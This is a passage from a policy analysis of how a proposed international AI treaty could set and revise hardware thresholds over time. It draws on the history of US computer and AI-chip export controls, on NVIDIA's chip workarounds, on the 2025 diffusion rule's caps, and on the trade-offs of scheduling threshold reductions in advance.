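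The restrictions also cover the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and advances in manufacturing them, although factories could keep making existing designs. Scher and colleagues include chip design because efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide. If governments could enforce the hardware restrictions, unintended coverage would slow as well as erosion, and a threshold of 16 might remain sensible for decades.

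### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Restrictions would hurt many people outside the companies that build the most advanced models, since cheaper training and faster chips have many harmless uses.

Verification is harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. But the leading AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and the main hardware companies employ around a million. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project but admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a new approach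 undetected. Such a group is also the most likely source of methods that work on small clusters.

Watching researchers may be less effective than it seemed when MIRI wrote the draft. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing AI systems were not obviously capable of advancing the creation of superintelligence through their own work. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. MIRI warns that research restrictions become harder to verify once systems able to do AI research are widespread. Copies of a model leave no employment record, so inspectors could not track their work the way they can by interviewing a scientist about a new job.

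Another objection is that the restrictions may be partly unnecessary, because training methods might improve more slowly under a treaty anyway. Developers discover and test methods by running experiments, which need chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They study the "time horizon" measured by METR, an AI evaluation group, which is the length of task that AI agents can complete, measured by how long it takes a person. The time horizon and the computation used for AI both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues show that if investment in computation also drives improvements in algorithms, growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in computation.

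Taken literally, their result means that a freeze on computation would also end progress in what AI agents can do. Even a partial slowdown in that progress would change the prospects for a hardware threshold. Suppose efficiency improved 3× in the first year and each later year's gain was the square root of the one before (1.7×, then 1.3×, and so on). The total gain would never exceed 9×, and N would level off at 1.8 H100-equivalents instead of falling towards zero.

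Whitfill and colleagues describe their experimental support as limited. Their model also assumes that AI systems cannot keep improving AI software without more hardware. That assumption is a serious limitation here, because a treaty that froze hardware would leave millions of existing chips that could run such systems.

If future methods help only very large training runs, the restrictions would be a heavy burden and add little protection. But if some of those methods work on sixteen chips, repeatedly lowering the threshold cannot replace a research ban for long.

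### How low can a threshold go?

A threshold is useful only if governments can enforce it, and MIRI already doubts that they could reliably enforce one of 16 H100s. It acknowledges that higher thresholds are easier to monitor, since a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. But it gave this little weight because it was mainly concerned with how dangerous the trained models might be.

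At one H100-equivalent, a limit on clusters becomes a limit on individual chips. The draft requires only "reasonable" efforts to monitor sales above that size and does not make owners register every chip, because Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain once governments have collected the clusters. That expectation makes sense with a threshold of 16. With a threshold of 2, someone who owned three loose H100s would be breaking the treaty, and governments would need a register of individual chips to detect the violation. With a threshold of a third of an H100, the register would have to include gaming cards.

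A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its training thresholds extended this reasoning and thought someone might be able to build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP. One H100 could do that much computation in about 27 hours, and the largest cluster that the draft leaves undeclared could do it in under two. Nobody could enforce a rule against training runs that small, so the commenter thought the plan should not depend on one.

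Another reader thought a limit of 16 H100s was already too low. The largest known training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s would take almost 2,000 years to complete one at 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Since models of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader saw no reason to be so strict. The reader instead suggested a limit of about 64 H100s, so that such a run would take about 50 years even if training methods became ten times as efficient.

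MIRI's side replied that most of the difference came from the choice of training threshold, because the reader was protecting against runs 500 times larger than the draft allows. Sixty-four H100s would reach the draft's limit in six months. The reply also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which would cut the reader's answer to about 32 chips. The reader's tenfold allowance for better methods looks small too. The reader wanted protection for 50 years, but methods improving 3× a year would improve tenfold in 2.1 years.

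A treaty could still reasonably adopt the reader's starting assumption and begin with a much higher threshold. If the parties accepted models on the scale of 5 × 10^26 FLOP as safe, and wanted an undeclared cluster to need two years to train one, they could begin at 8,000 H100-equivalents. The threshold would then have to fall by a factor of three each year, reaching 100, where detection becomes difficult, in four years and MIRI's 16 in less than six. So even a 500-fold disagreement about where the danger begins changes when a given threshold is needed by only a few years, unless progress in training methods slows down.

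### Plan A's time limit

If neither tightening the hardware threshold nor restricting research can work indefinitely, a treaty might aim to finish its task before the threshold fails. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) takes roughly this approach. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in July 2026 to recommend what it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Until then, AI developers continue to improve their models, but slowly and under joint monitoring.

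Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a personal account by a contributor to the scenario, advises governments to get what they want from the deal "within a decade or two" because arms control agreements tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. Hidden chips are another reason for the time limit. The AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, and it calculates that a country using the remaining 1.5% for a secret project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

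Chips and algorithms keep improving, and Astral Codex Ten expects university-grade hardware to be enough to train a dangerous AI within a few decades. It argues that countries that distrust each other could then no longer make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Stopping this trend entirely might require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown, so Plan A tries only to delay it.

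The estimate of "a few decades" is hard to reconcile with efficiency tripling every year. At that rate, after 5.7 years, a two-year run on sixteen H100s, a university-sized cluster, could match a model that now takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. For that to take 20 years, efficiency could improve by no more than 1.36× a year. The longer estimate could still be right if dangerous AI needs far more computation than today's largest models, or if the deal itself slows research considerably.

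The secret-project estimate is uncertain as well. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up on open questions, reports that members of the scenario's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The scenario also models a much larger project than a cluster just below MIRI's threshold. In one branch, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

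Plan A also differs from the MIRI draft on research. The AI Futures Project wants all AI research to be public, so that governments can see what developers are doing and object to it. Companies would then have less reason to race for discoveries they could not keep secret, and governments would steer them towards progress that depends on large amounts of computing power. But a secret project could also read about every new method. One critic of the plan wanted penalties for researchers who share discoveries, like those for leaking nuclear secrets. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI and developers' safety claims, but was open to them if there were political will for them.

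A commenter in the same discussion suggested restricting the supply of chips much more severely while letting research on algorithms continue. The shortage of hardware for experiments would slow that research, and the commenter guessed that in many cases this could gain 15 to 30 years. The mechanism resembles the one in Whitfill's model, but the slowdown would have to be drastic. For N(t) to stay above one H100 for 15 years, training efficiency could grow by only about 20% a year, and for 30 years by only about 10%.

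## What happened when governments revised hardware thresholds before?

Export controls provide the longest record of governments revising a limit on computing hardware. The United States has long required a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. Between 1992 and 2002, officials raised that limit almost a thousandfold because ordinary computers kept catching up with it. In October 2022 they introduced separate limits for AI chips. They have since both raised and lowered those limits, and have changed what they measure about once a year.

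### A thousandfold rise in ten years

In the 1990s, American officials measured computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated the figure from the design of a machine's processors, so nobody had to test the machine. From January 1996, the government also sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell any computer to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and almost none to tier 4, which included Iran and Libya. Most of the argument was about tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

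The table shows the speed above which a sale to tier 3 needed a licence. The first two limits predate the tiers. Most of the figures appear in McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a report for Congress, and in GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.

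| Date | Limit for civilian buyers | Limit for military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | 0.75 weighted teraflops |

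Officials did not change the civilian limit for three and a half years after January 1996, then raised it twelvefold in the 18 months to January 2001. They chose the new values by asking manufacturers what they were about to sell. In August 2000, according to GAO, the industry expected an eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so the government set the limit at 28,000. The next increase came little more than four months later. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS exactly matched the rating of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. In practice, officials based the limit on a reference product, although no formula required them to.

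Allies did not always agree on how fast to raise thresholds. The United States and Japan had coordinated their supercomputer sales since 1984, but in 1993 the United States raised its limit under their agreement to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500 MTOPS, as McLoughlin and Fergusson report.

### Between what was unstoppable and what armies needed

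The 1996 limits rested largely on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. Goodman and his colleagues looked for a limit between two bounds. The lower bound was the speed of computers already too common to control, since a limit below it would be unenforceable. The upper bound was the speed that important military work required, since a limit above it would leave some computers capable of that work uncontrolled.

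Goodman and colleagues estimated in 1995 that the lowest enforceable threshold was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and they expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many American security programs ran on computers rated at about 7,000 MTOPS, and others needed 10,000 or more. The US government set the threshold for civilian buyers at 7,000 and kept it there until 1999, two years after the study expected that level to become unenforceable.

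GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) criticised the evidence for both bounds. The Stanford team judged whether a computer was controllable from factors such as its size, its price, how many units existed and how easily a buyer could upgrade it, but its cut-offs were vague. For example, it put the number of units at which tracking became difficult at between 200 and several thousand. The team also lacked good data on what China or Russia could do with faster computers, because the American government did not collect such data systematically. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when their own study said that computers below 4,000 could not be controlled.

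The Energy Department finished its study of the nuclear risks in June 1998, two and a half years after the government raised the limits. It concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions. By then, the higher limits had cut the number of computer export licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had illegally obtained 17 American computers.

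The two bounds also moved differently. Ordinary computers got faster every year, while many military tasks needed no more computing than before. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite the well-known example of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, which engineers designed on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer with about a quarter of the power of later mass-produced Pentium chips. In their follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked whether any range of limits still met the conditions for useful control, and identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. So when the government raised the limit to that level in 2000, it gave up control over hardware with known military uses because it thought it could not stop that hardware from spreading.

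GAO questioned the US government's grounds for raising its export thresholds, which were that more powerful computers had become "widely available" or "uncontrollable". In 1998, it found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, because Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. In 2000, it testified that no law or regulation defined either term.

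### The 180-day wait

Congress tried to slow the process down with *Public Law 105–85* (1997), the defence act for fiscal year 1998. The law required exporters to give notice before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Several agencies then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS level, but the change would take effect only 180 days after a report to Congress. The report had to cover whether other countries sold such computers, all the computers' potential military uses, and how those uses would affect national security.

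The wait of about 180 days applied to the notice level, and the President could still raise the licence limit at once. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the civilian licence limit to 12,300 MTOPS on the day it was published. It kept the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS until the notice level could rise. In the meantime, a company could sell a 10,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese business without a licence, but it still had to give notice and wait ten days.

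Even a half-year wait was long compared with the pace of the industry. A notice level of 12,500 MTOPS took effect on 14 August 2000, and sixteen days later the President announced that it would rise to 28,000. The Congressional Record shows that David Dreier had already proposed in the House that the wait be cut to 60 days. Congress adopted the 60-day wait in October 2000, and the amended text appears in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. But Congress kept the reporting duty, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer controls.

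The reporting duty did little to improve the government's reasons for raising the thresholds. The President's report of August 2000 discussed only 22 of the 172 known military applications. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the January 2002 increase was also poorly justified. It noted that unrestricted sales of computers rated between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS would give countries of concern machines they had struggled to build themselves. GAO suggested that Congress insist on a full justification before any further change, but Congress never did.

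A notice period in a treaty would create a problem that Congress did not face. If training methods improve 3× a year, then after 180 days a cluster could train models as good as those that a cluster 1.7 times as large could have trained at the start. That delay may be acceptable for a planned change, but it is long after a sudden invention.

### How clusters defeated MTOPS

Export officials rated each computer separately, so a buyer could import many legal machines and connect them. By 1999, engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary components, more than double the licence limit even after it rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000. GAO printed photographs of two such clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and one at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring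 clusters gave "a false sense of security".

A cluster was not a perfect substitute for a supercomputer. Experts at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run because, without a vendor's software, people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. That helps explain why those countries still had trouble building the largest systems. But the difficulty came from a lack of skill, which a limit on the speed of single machines could not control.

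MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance. It depended mostly on the processor's clock speed and left out the time spent fetching data from memory or passing it between processors. In 1997, a group of officials, manufacturers and academics found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

The MIRI draft handles clusters better because it adds up the speed of all chips that share a site or work together. But it could miss chips at separate sites if nobody knows they are working together. The history of MTOPS suggests people will find cheaper ways to connect such chips.

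Replacing MTOPS took years. Experts had been suggesting alternatives since at least 1999. In December 2000, GAO called the measure "outdated and invalid" and asked for an expert panel. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already studying the matter, but Commerce did not convene the panel until 2004. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, accepted a new formula in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006.

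### Adjusted Peak Performance

The new measure was Adjusted Peak Performance. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains, it counts only arithmetic on long, precise numbers and multiplies the speed by a weight for the type of processor:

adjusted performance = weight × trillions of operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. With a limit of 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above 0.83 trillion operations per second, and an ordinary machine needed one above 2.5 trillion. Officials wanted this difference because vector supercomputers were rarer, easier to control and better at some military tasks. They also accepted that Chinese clusters already on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers were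 beyond their control.

Officials also had to convert their older limits into the new unit. For each limit, they found a chip with a matching MTOPS rating, calculated that chip's adjusted performance and rounded up. A 6-MTOPS limit, close to the speed of Intel's 386 processor from the 1980s, became 0.00001 in the new unit. The method is simple, but the result depends on which chip officials choose.

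The new formula also loosened the controls. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that, of 29 computers that had needed licences since 2002, 28 would no longer need one. GAO could not establish why officials had chosen 0.75 over the other values they considered, because nobody had recorded how they made the choice. The Defense Department replied that reviewing every military use was impractical and that computers lasted only three to six years.

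Later increases still took time to pass through the international group and Congress. In December 2009, the Wassenaar members agreed to raise the limit, and the President's report reached Congress in February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They agreed to another increase in December 2015, and that report reached Congress in June 2016.

### AI chips and the limit with two conditions

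The 2006 formula ignored arithmetic on short numbers because officials thought counting it made cheap computers look more powerful than they were. AI developers later came to rely on that arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) introduced limits for AI chips using the measure now called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which counts short-number operations again.

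A chip needed a licence for China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's A100, the chip before the H100, had a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it just met both conditions. The chip controls took effect on 21 October, while public comments stayed open until 12 December, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

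The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so NVIDIA could avoid it by changing one. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed, an H100 with its links slowed in the same way. Its TPP was still about 15,800, more than three times the limit, yet NVIDIA could sell it without a licence. The MIRI draft avoids this mistake because it covers any cluster that exceeds either the speed limit or the memory limit.

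In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about links, so any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 needed a licence. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needed one if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92. Without that second test, a manufacturer could have split one large chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and a buyer could have combined them in one machine. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19, and splitting it into smaller chips would leave the density the same.

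The revision had a side effect on gamers. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card, which has a TPP of about 5,300, had fallen outside the 2022 rule because its links were slow. It exceeded the new limit, and NVIDIA brought out a slightly slower version for China. The change in definition had unintentionally brought the card under the rule without any improvement in the card itself.

### The H20 and the limits of measuring speed

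The 2023 rule also created a lower tier of data-centre chips, which exporters could send to China only after notifying the government. The tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. NVIDIA then designed the H20 for Chinese customers. Its TPP was 2,368 and its density about 2.9, just below the TPP threshold in the first test and the density threshold in the second.

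The H20 has only 15% of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but its memory is larger (96 gigabytes instead of 80) and faster. That matters for inference (running a finished model), because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each piece of text, and it often spends longer reading than calculating. The H20 was weak for training but could match or beat the H100 at some inference work. This kind of work became more valuable soon after the H20 went on sale, because reasoning models run long computations.

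Critics of the H20 sales argued that a rule based on arithmetic performance had missed what made the chip useful. NVIDIA and its supporters replied that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei and other local suppliers. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed licences to export the H20 and other chips with similar memory or link speeds, and NVIDIA expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15% of the revenue. At least one legal workaround, the H20, sold in large numbers after October 2023, which qualifies Aarne and Petrie's observation that smuggling replaced legal workarounds after that date.

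The H20 also shows why the memory limit that MIRI added in April 2026 matters. Under the original limit on speed alone, an owner could have kept 106 H20s without declaring them. With the memory limit, an owner could keep only 13.

### The rules of 2026

In January 2026, the US government loosened its export rules for the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Exporters still needed a licence to sell it to China, but officials would now consider applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. The new policy covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 (the H200's is about 15,800) and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2023 rule had not included memory speed. The new policy also tied the number of chips sold to China to sales in the United States.

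Another gap was that Chinese companies could rent NVIDIA chips in foreign data centres without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Controlling who uses a chip is closer to what a treaty would have to do than controlling where it is sold. A January 2025 rule would have capped the chips that most countries could buy, but the government abandoned it before companies had to comply.

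### Delay, direction and pressure

Officials took between eleven months and more than five years to respond after a measure stopped working. The last column of the table shows how much training methods would improve during each delay at a rate of 3× a year.

| Problem | Start | First response | Delay | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO finds MTOPS invalid | December 2000 | April 2006 | 5 years 4 months | about 350× |
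| NVIDIA sells chips with slower links | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months | 2.7× |
| The new rule leaves out memory | October 2023 | April 2025 | 18 months | 5.2× |

The two short delays are probably the better guide to what a determined government can do. But in both cases the United States could act alone. The 2006 change needed the agreement of 40 states, and a treaty would need at least its main parties to agree. Three cases are also too few to give a reliable average.

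The old export limits on computers only went up. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) called the January 2001 increase the President's sixth revision, and every later revision was also an increase. The Cox Committee, a House inquiry into technology transfers to China, proposed lowering the limits if China refused to let inspectors check how it used American computers. Its public report appeared in May 1999, but the government announced another increase that July.

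Computer manufacturers pressed for most of these increases, arguing that foreign competitors would otherwise take their sales. In 2004, China bought only $780 million of American computers and components, about 3% of such exports. McLoughlin and Fergusson also describe a broader argument that export revenue paid for the research that kept American technology ahead. Opponents in Congress replied that selling advanced computers to possible adversaries was unlikely to make the country safer, but they only delayed the increases. The AI chip limits have gone down as well as up, perhaps because officials now see AI as a direct contest with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the 2023 revision was meant to restrict China further.

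The direction in which governments moved the old limits is an imperfect guide to revising a treaty's thresholds, because export controls and the treaty have different aims. Export controls are meant to keep a lead over other countries, so there is little reason to refuse a sale once a rival can buy an equivalent computer elsewhere. A treaty like MIRI's is meant to stop everyone from reaching a fixed level of ability. The spread of faster chips makes its threshold harder to enforce without making the hardware any safer.

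Export rules also govern sales, while a treaty would cover hardware that people already hold. A tighter export rule reduces the seller's future sales but lets earlier customers keep what they bought. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, according to its technical report. It released the model in December 2024, more than a year after the United States had tightened its export rule to cover those chips. A treaty that lowered its threshold would have to cover chips like these, even though their owners would have broken no rule by buying them.

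## Could the treaty fix future thresholds in advance?

The parties could write future thresholds, with dates, into the treaty when they sign it. They would then not have to negotiate each change, which would avoid long delays like those in export controls. But negotiators would have to guess how fast technology will improve, and a guess that holds for three years may be badly wrong after ten.

### What a schedule contains

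A fixed schedule needs a starting value, a list of later values, something that triggers each step, and a rule for what happens after the last one. For the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the clause might look like this, with invented dates:

> 1. The hardware threshold is 16 H100-equivalents from 1 January 2028, 8 from 1 January 2029, 4 from 1 January 2030 and 2 from 1 January 2031.
> 2. Each step takes effect on its date without a further decision. The Executive Council may cancel or postpone a step only if all its members agree at least 90 days beforehand.
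> 3. Anyone whose hardware a step will cover must declare the hardware before the step takes effect.
> 4. The parties will review the schedule during 2031. If they have not agreed on new values by the end of that year, the threshold stays at 2.

Halving the threshold each year would fully offset training methods that improve 2× a year, which is close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for large runs. If methods improve 3× a year, the threshold would still become less effective, but more slowly than a constant one. At that rate, suppose a model takes two years to train on 16 H100s at the start. Three years later, the largest undeclared cluster could train it in seven months, compared with 27 days under a constant threshold.

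This clause changes the threshold on fixed calendar dates, because chips and algorithms will keep improving while governments ratify the treaty. If the treaty came into force two years late, its first threshold would be 4. Counting the dates from entry into force would make the start easier for governments, but the values would depend on forecasts that were already two years old.

### Turning the veto around

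Without a schedule, the threshold stays at 16 until the parties agree to change it, so any party with a veto can block tightening by doing nothing. If the treaty schedules reductions in advance, the parties bargain once, and the threshold then falls on each date unless they all agree to stop it. A single party can keep the reductions going by vetoing any proposal to stop them.

Suppose the Council has two members, and each has a 10% chance of opposing any given step, independently of the other. If every step needs fresh consent, each passes 81% of the time, and all three steps in the clause pass only 53% of the time. Under the schedule, a step fails only if both members oppose it, so all three take effect 97% of the time. With five members, all three steps pass only 21% of the time under fresh consent but almost always take effect under the schedule. This calculation leaves out that real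 governments influence one another, and that one that doesn't get its way may quit or cheat.

Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and would require only a few parties to approve a change so that the agreement can respond quickly. Fewer parties would then have a veto, but either China or the United States could still block any change on its own.

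A schedule also makes thresholds hard to loosen. If a threshold of 4 turned out to be needlessly strict, one party could insist on keeping it. Scher and colleagues would probably accept that risk, since they favour cautious limits.

Owners and chipmakers benefit from knowing the dates in advance. A laboratory that bought a server with eight H100s in 2028 would know that its duties began in 2030, because the 2029 threshold is exactly 8 and the rule applies only above it. A manufacturer would know that a single Blackwell Ultra, at 2.5 H100-equivalents, would be over the limit from 2031. Governments could also put all four values into national law at once instead of returning to their legislatures every year. The drawback is that buyers can stock up before the threshold drops.

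### Falling limits in AI proposals

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called on governments to shut down all large clusters and cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI system. He wanted them to lower the cap over the following years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms, but he did not specify dates or values.

If a treaty lowers its training threshold over time, it also needs to lower its hardware threshold. Otherwise, the largest undeclared cluster could reach the banned level sooner every year.

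The MIRI draft has its own optional schedule for the treaty's first 120 days. Governments would bring sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring in the first 10 days, sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and the remaining sites, down to 16 H100-equivalents and including those hardest to find, in the last 80. The effective threshold would fall more than 6,000-fold in four months. These steps require no forecast of technology, since their order depends only on how easy the sites are to find.

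Scher and colleagues also describe a slower route to the agreement itself, in which countries would begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and add restrictions as political will grew. Each stage needs new consent, so a government that lost interest could halt the process by waiting.

### The caps in the American diffusion rule

The closest precedent is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. It let 18 close allies buy AI chips almost freely and kept the existing near-ban on sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. For all other countries, it set caps measured in TPP.

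AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists the caps. Each capped country could receive a total of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) from 2025 to 2027, and up to twice that if its government gave the United States certain assurances. Companies that met strict security conditions got separate caps for each country where they operated, which rose every quarter from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) at the start of 2025 to 5,064 million (about 320,000 H100s) at the start of 2027.

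The company caps worked like a fixed schedule of nine dated values, and moving from one to the next required no new decision. Unlike a treaty threshold, they limited purchases and rose over time. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), officials set the caps one generation behind what they thought developers needed to train the most advanced models.

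Security was the main reason for the rule. Its preamble, in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), warns that advanced AI could help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a commercial aim, that the world's AI should run "on American rails". BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says the rule published several years of values at once, as a "three-year roadmap", to give industry predictability.

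### Fewer chips under the same cap

A cap in TPP allows fewer chips as each chip gets faster. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, converted the caps into numbers of newer chips using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The last column is CSIS's own estimate for a typical new chip in 2027, which assumes performance doubles every 1.9 years.

| Cap | H100s | B200s | GB300s | Chips of 2027 |
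|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | 21,987 | 13,192 | 6,373 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 320,000 | 140,666 | 84,400 | 40,773 |
| One small buyer without a licence, per year | 1,700 | 742 | 449 | 217 |

Under the cap, a company could have bought about 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025. By 2027 the cap would have risen eightfold, but the company could have bought only about 41,000 of the newest chips.

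CSIS concludes that seemingly generous caps become more restrictive over time. They do relative to the leaders, but the computing power a country can own stays the same. A treaty meant to keep a fixed level of ability out of reach should allow fewer chips as they get faster.

Part of the shrinkage comes from measuring chips in TPP. By CSIS's figures, a GB300, which uses the Blackwell Ultra design, equals 3.8 H100s, but in 16-bit arithmetic it equals about 2.5. The figures probably differ because TPP is based on whichever number format gives a chip its highest score, and the GB300 is especially fast on 4-bit numbers. Measured in 16-bit arithmetic, the country cap would have allowed about 20,000 GB300s instead of 13,192. Officials who write a schedule in TPP therefore also have to predict which number formats chip designers will favour.

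The company caps also implied a forecast of the frontier. Their eightfold rise in two years is slightly more than the growth of leading AI supercomputers, which double every nine months, or 6.3× in two years. It is far less than the growth of leading training runs, which grow 5× a year, or 25× in two years. Whether approved companies would have stayed one generation behind or fallen much further back therefore depends on which trend is used.

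### Withdrawal after four months

The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), strongly opposed the rule, calling it "poorly calibrated" and saying that officials had drawn it up without accurate market data. It also complained that the quotas covered mainstream products, including consumer ones, regardless of cluster size. SIA's members stood to lose sales, but the complaint about cluster size is fair, and a treaty threshold like MIRI's would largely avoid that problem.

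On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the duties were due to begin, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, Morrison Foerster reports. The new administration, which had taken office in January, promised a replacement, and officials later drafted one that would have based licences on how much computing power a company wanted to buy, but they withdrew the draft before issuing it, according to Fudan University.

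Companies never had to comply with the rule's values, so nobody can tell whether those values were well chosen. The rule failed because one government could cancel it alone. A treaty schedule would be harder to cancel because another country would be relying on it, but either side could still leave the treaty.

### Forecasts that go wrong

The old computer controls show how far a reasonable forecast can miss. Goodman and colleagues' 1995 forecast implied that the lowest enforceable limit would rise by about 25% a year. A schedule extending this rate would have reached about 21,000 MTOPS in 2002, when the actual limit was nine times as high. Lobbying contributed to the difference, but popular servers had also become that fast.

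An error in the assumed rate of improvement compounds. If training methods improve 20% faster each year than negotiators expected, the threshold is 1.2 times as high as it should be after one year and about twice as high after four. If a sudden invention makes training seven times as efficient, every value in the schedule from then on is seven times as high as it should be, even if the forecast was otherwise perfect.

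Such a surprise came a week after the diffusion rule was published. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the computing cost. The research firm did not think this made large clusters unnecessary, because it expected other developers to use the same techniques to build bigger and better models. But it warned that the rule's caps could become obsolete as AI evolved.

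A party that comes to dislike the schedule cannot block the next step, and it can change the values only with the other side's agreement, so it has to comply, cheat or leave. The temptation to cheat or leave would probably grow. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more of them want the capability, and the gap between this demand and the access a control regime allows gets wider. A falling threshold adds to the discontent by imposing duties on more owners every year.

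### Short schedules and failed reviews

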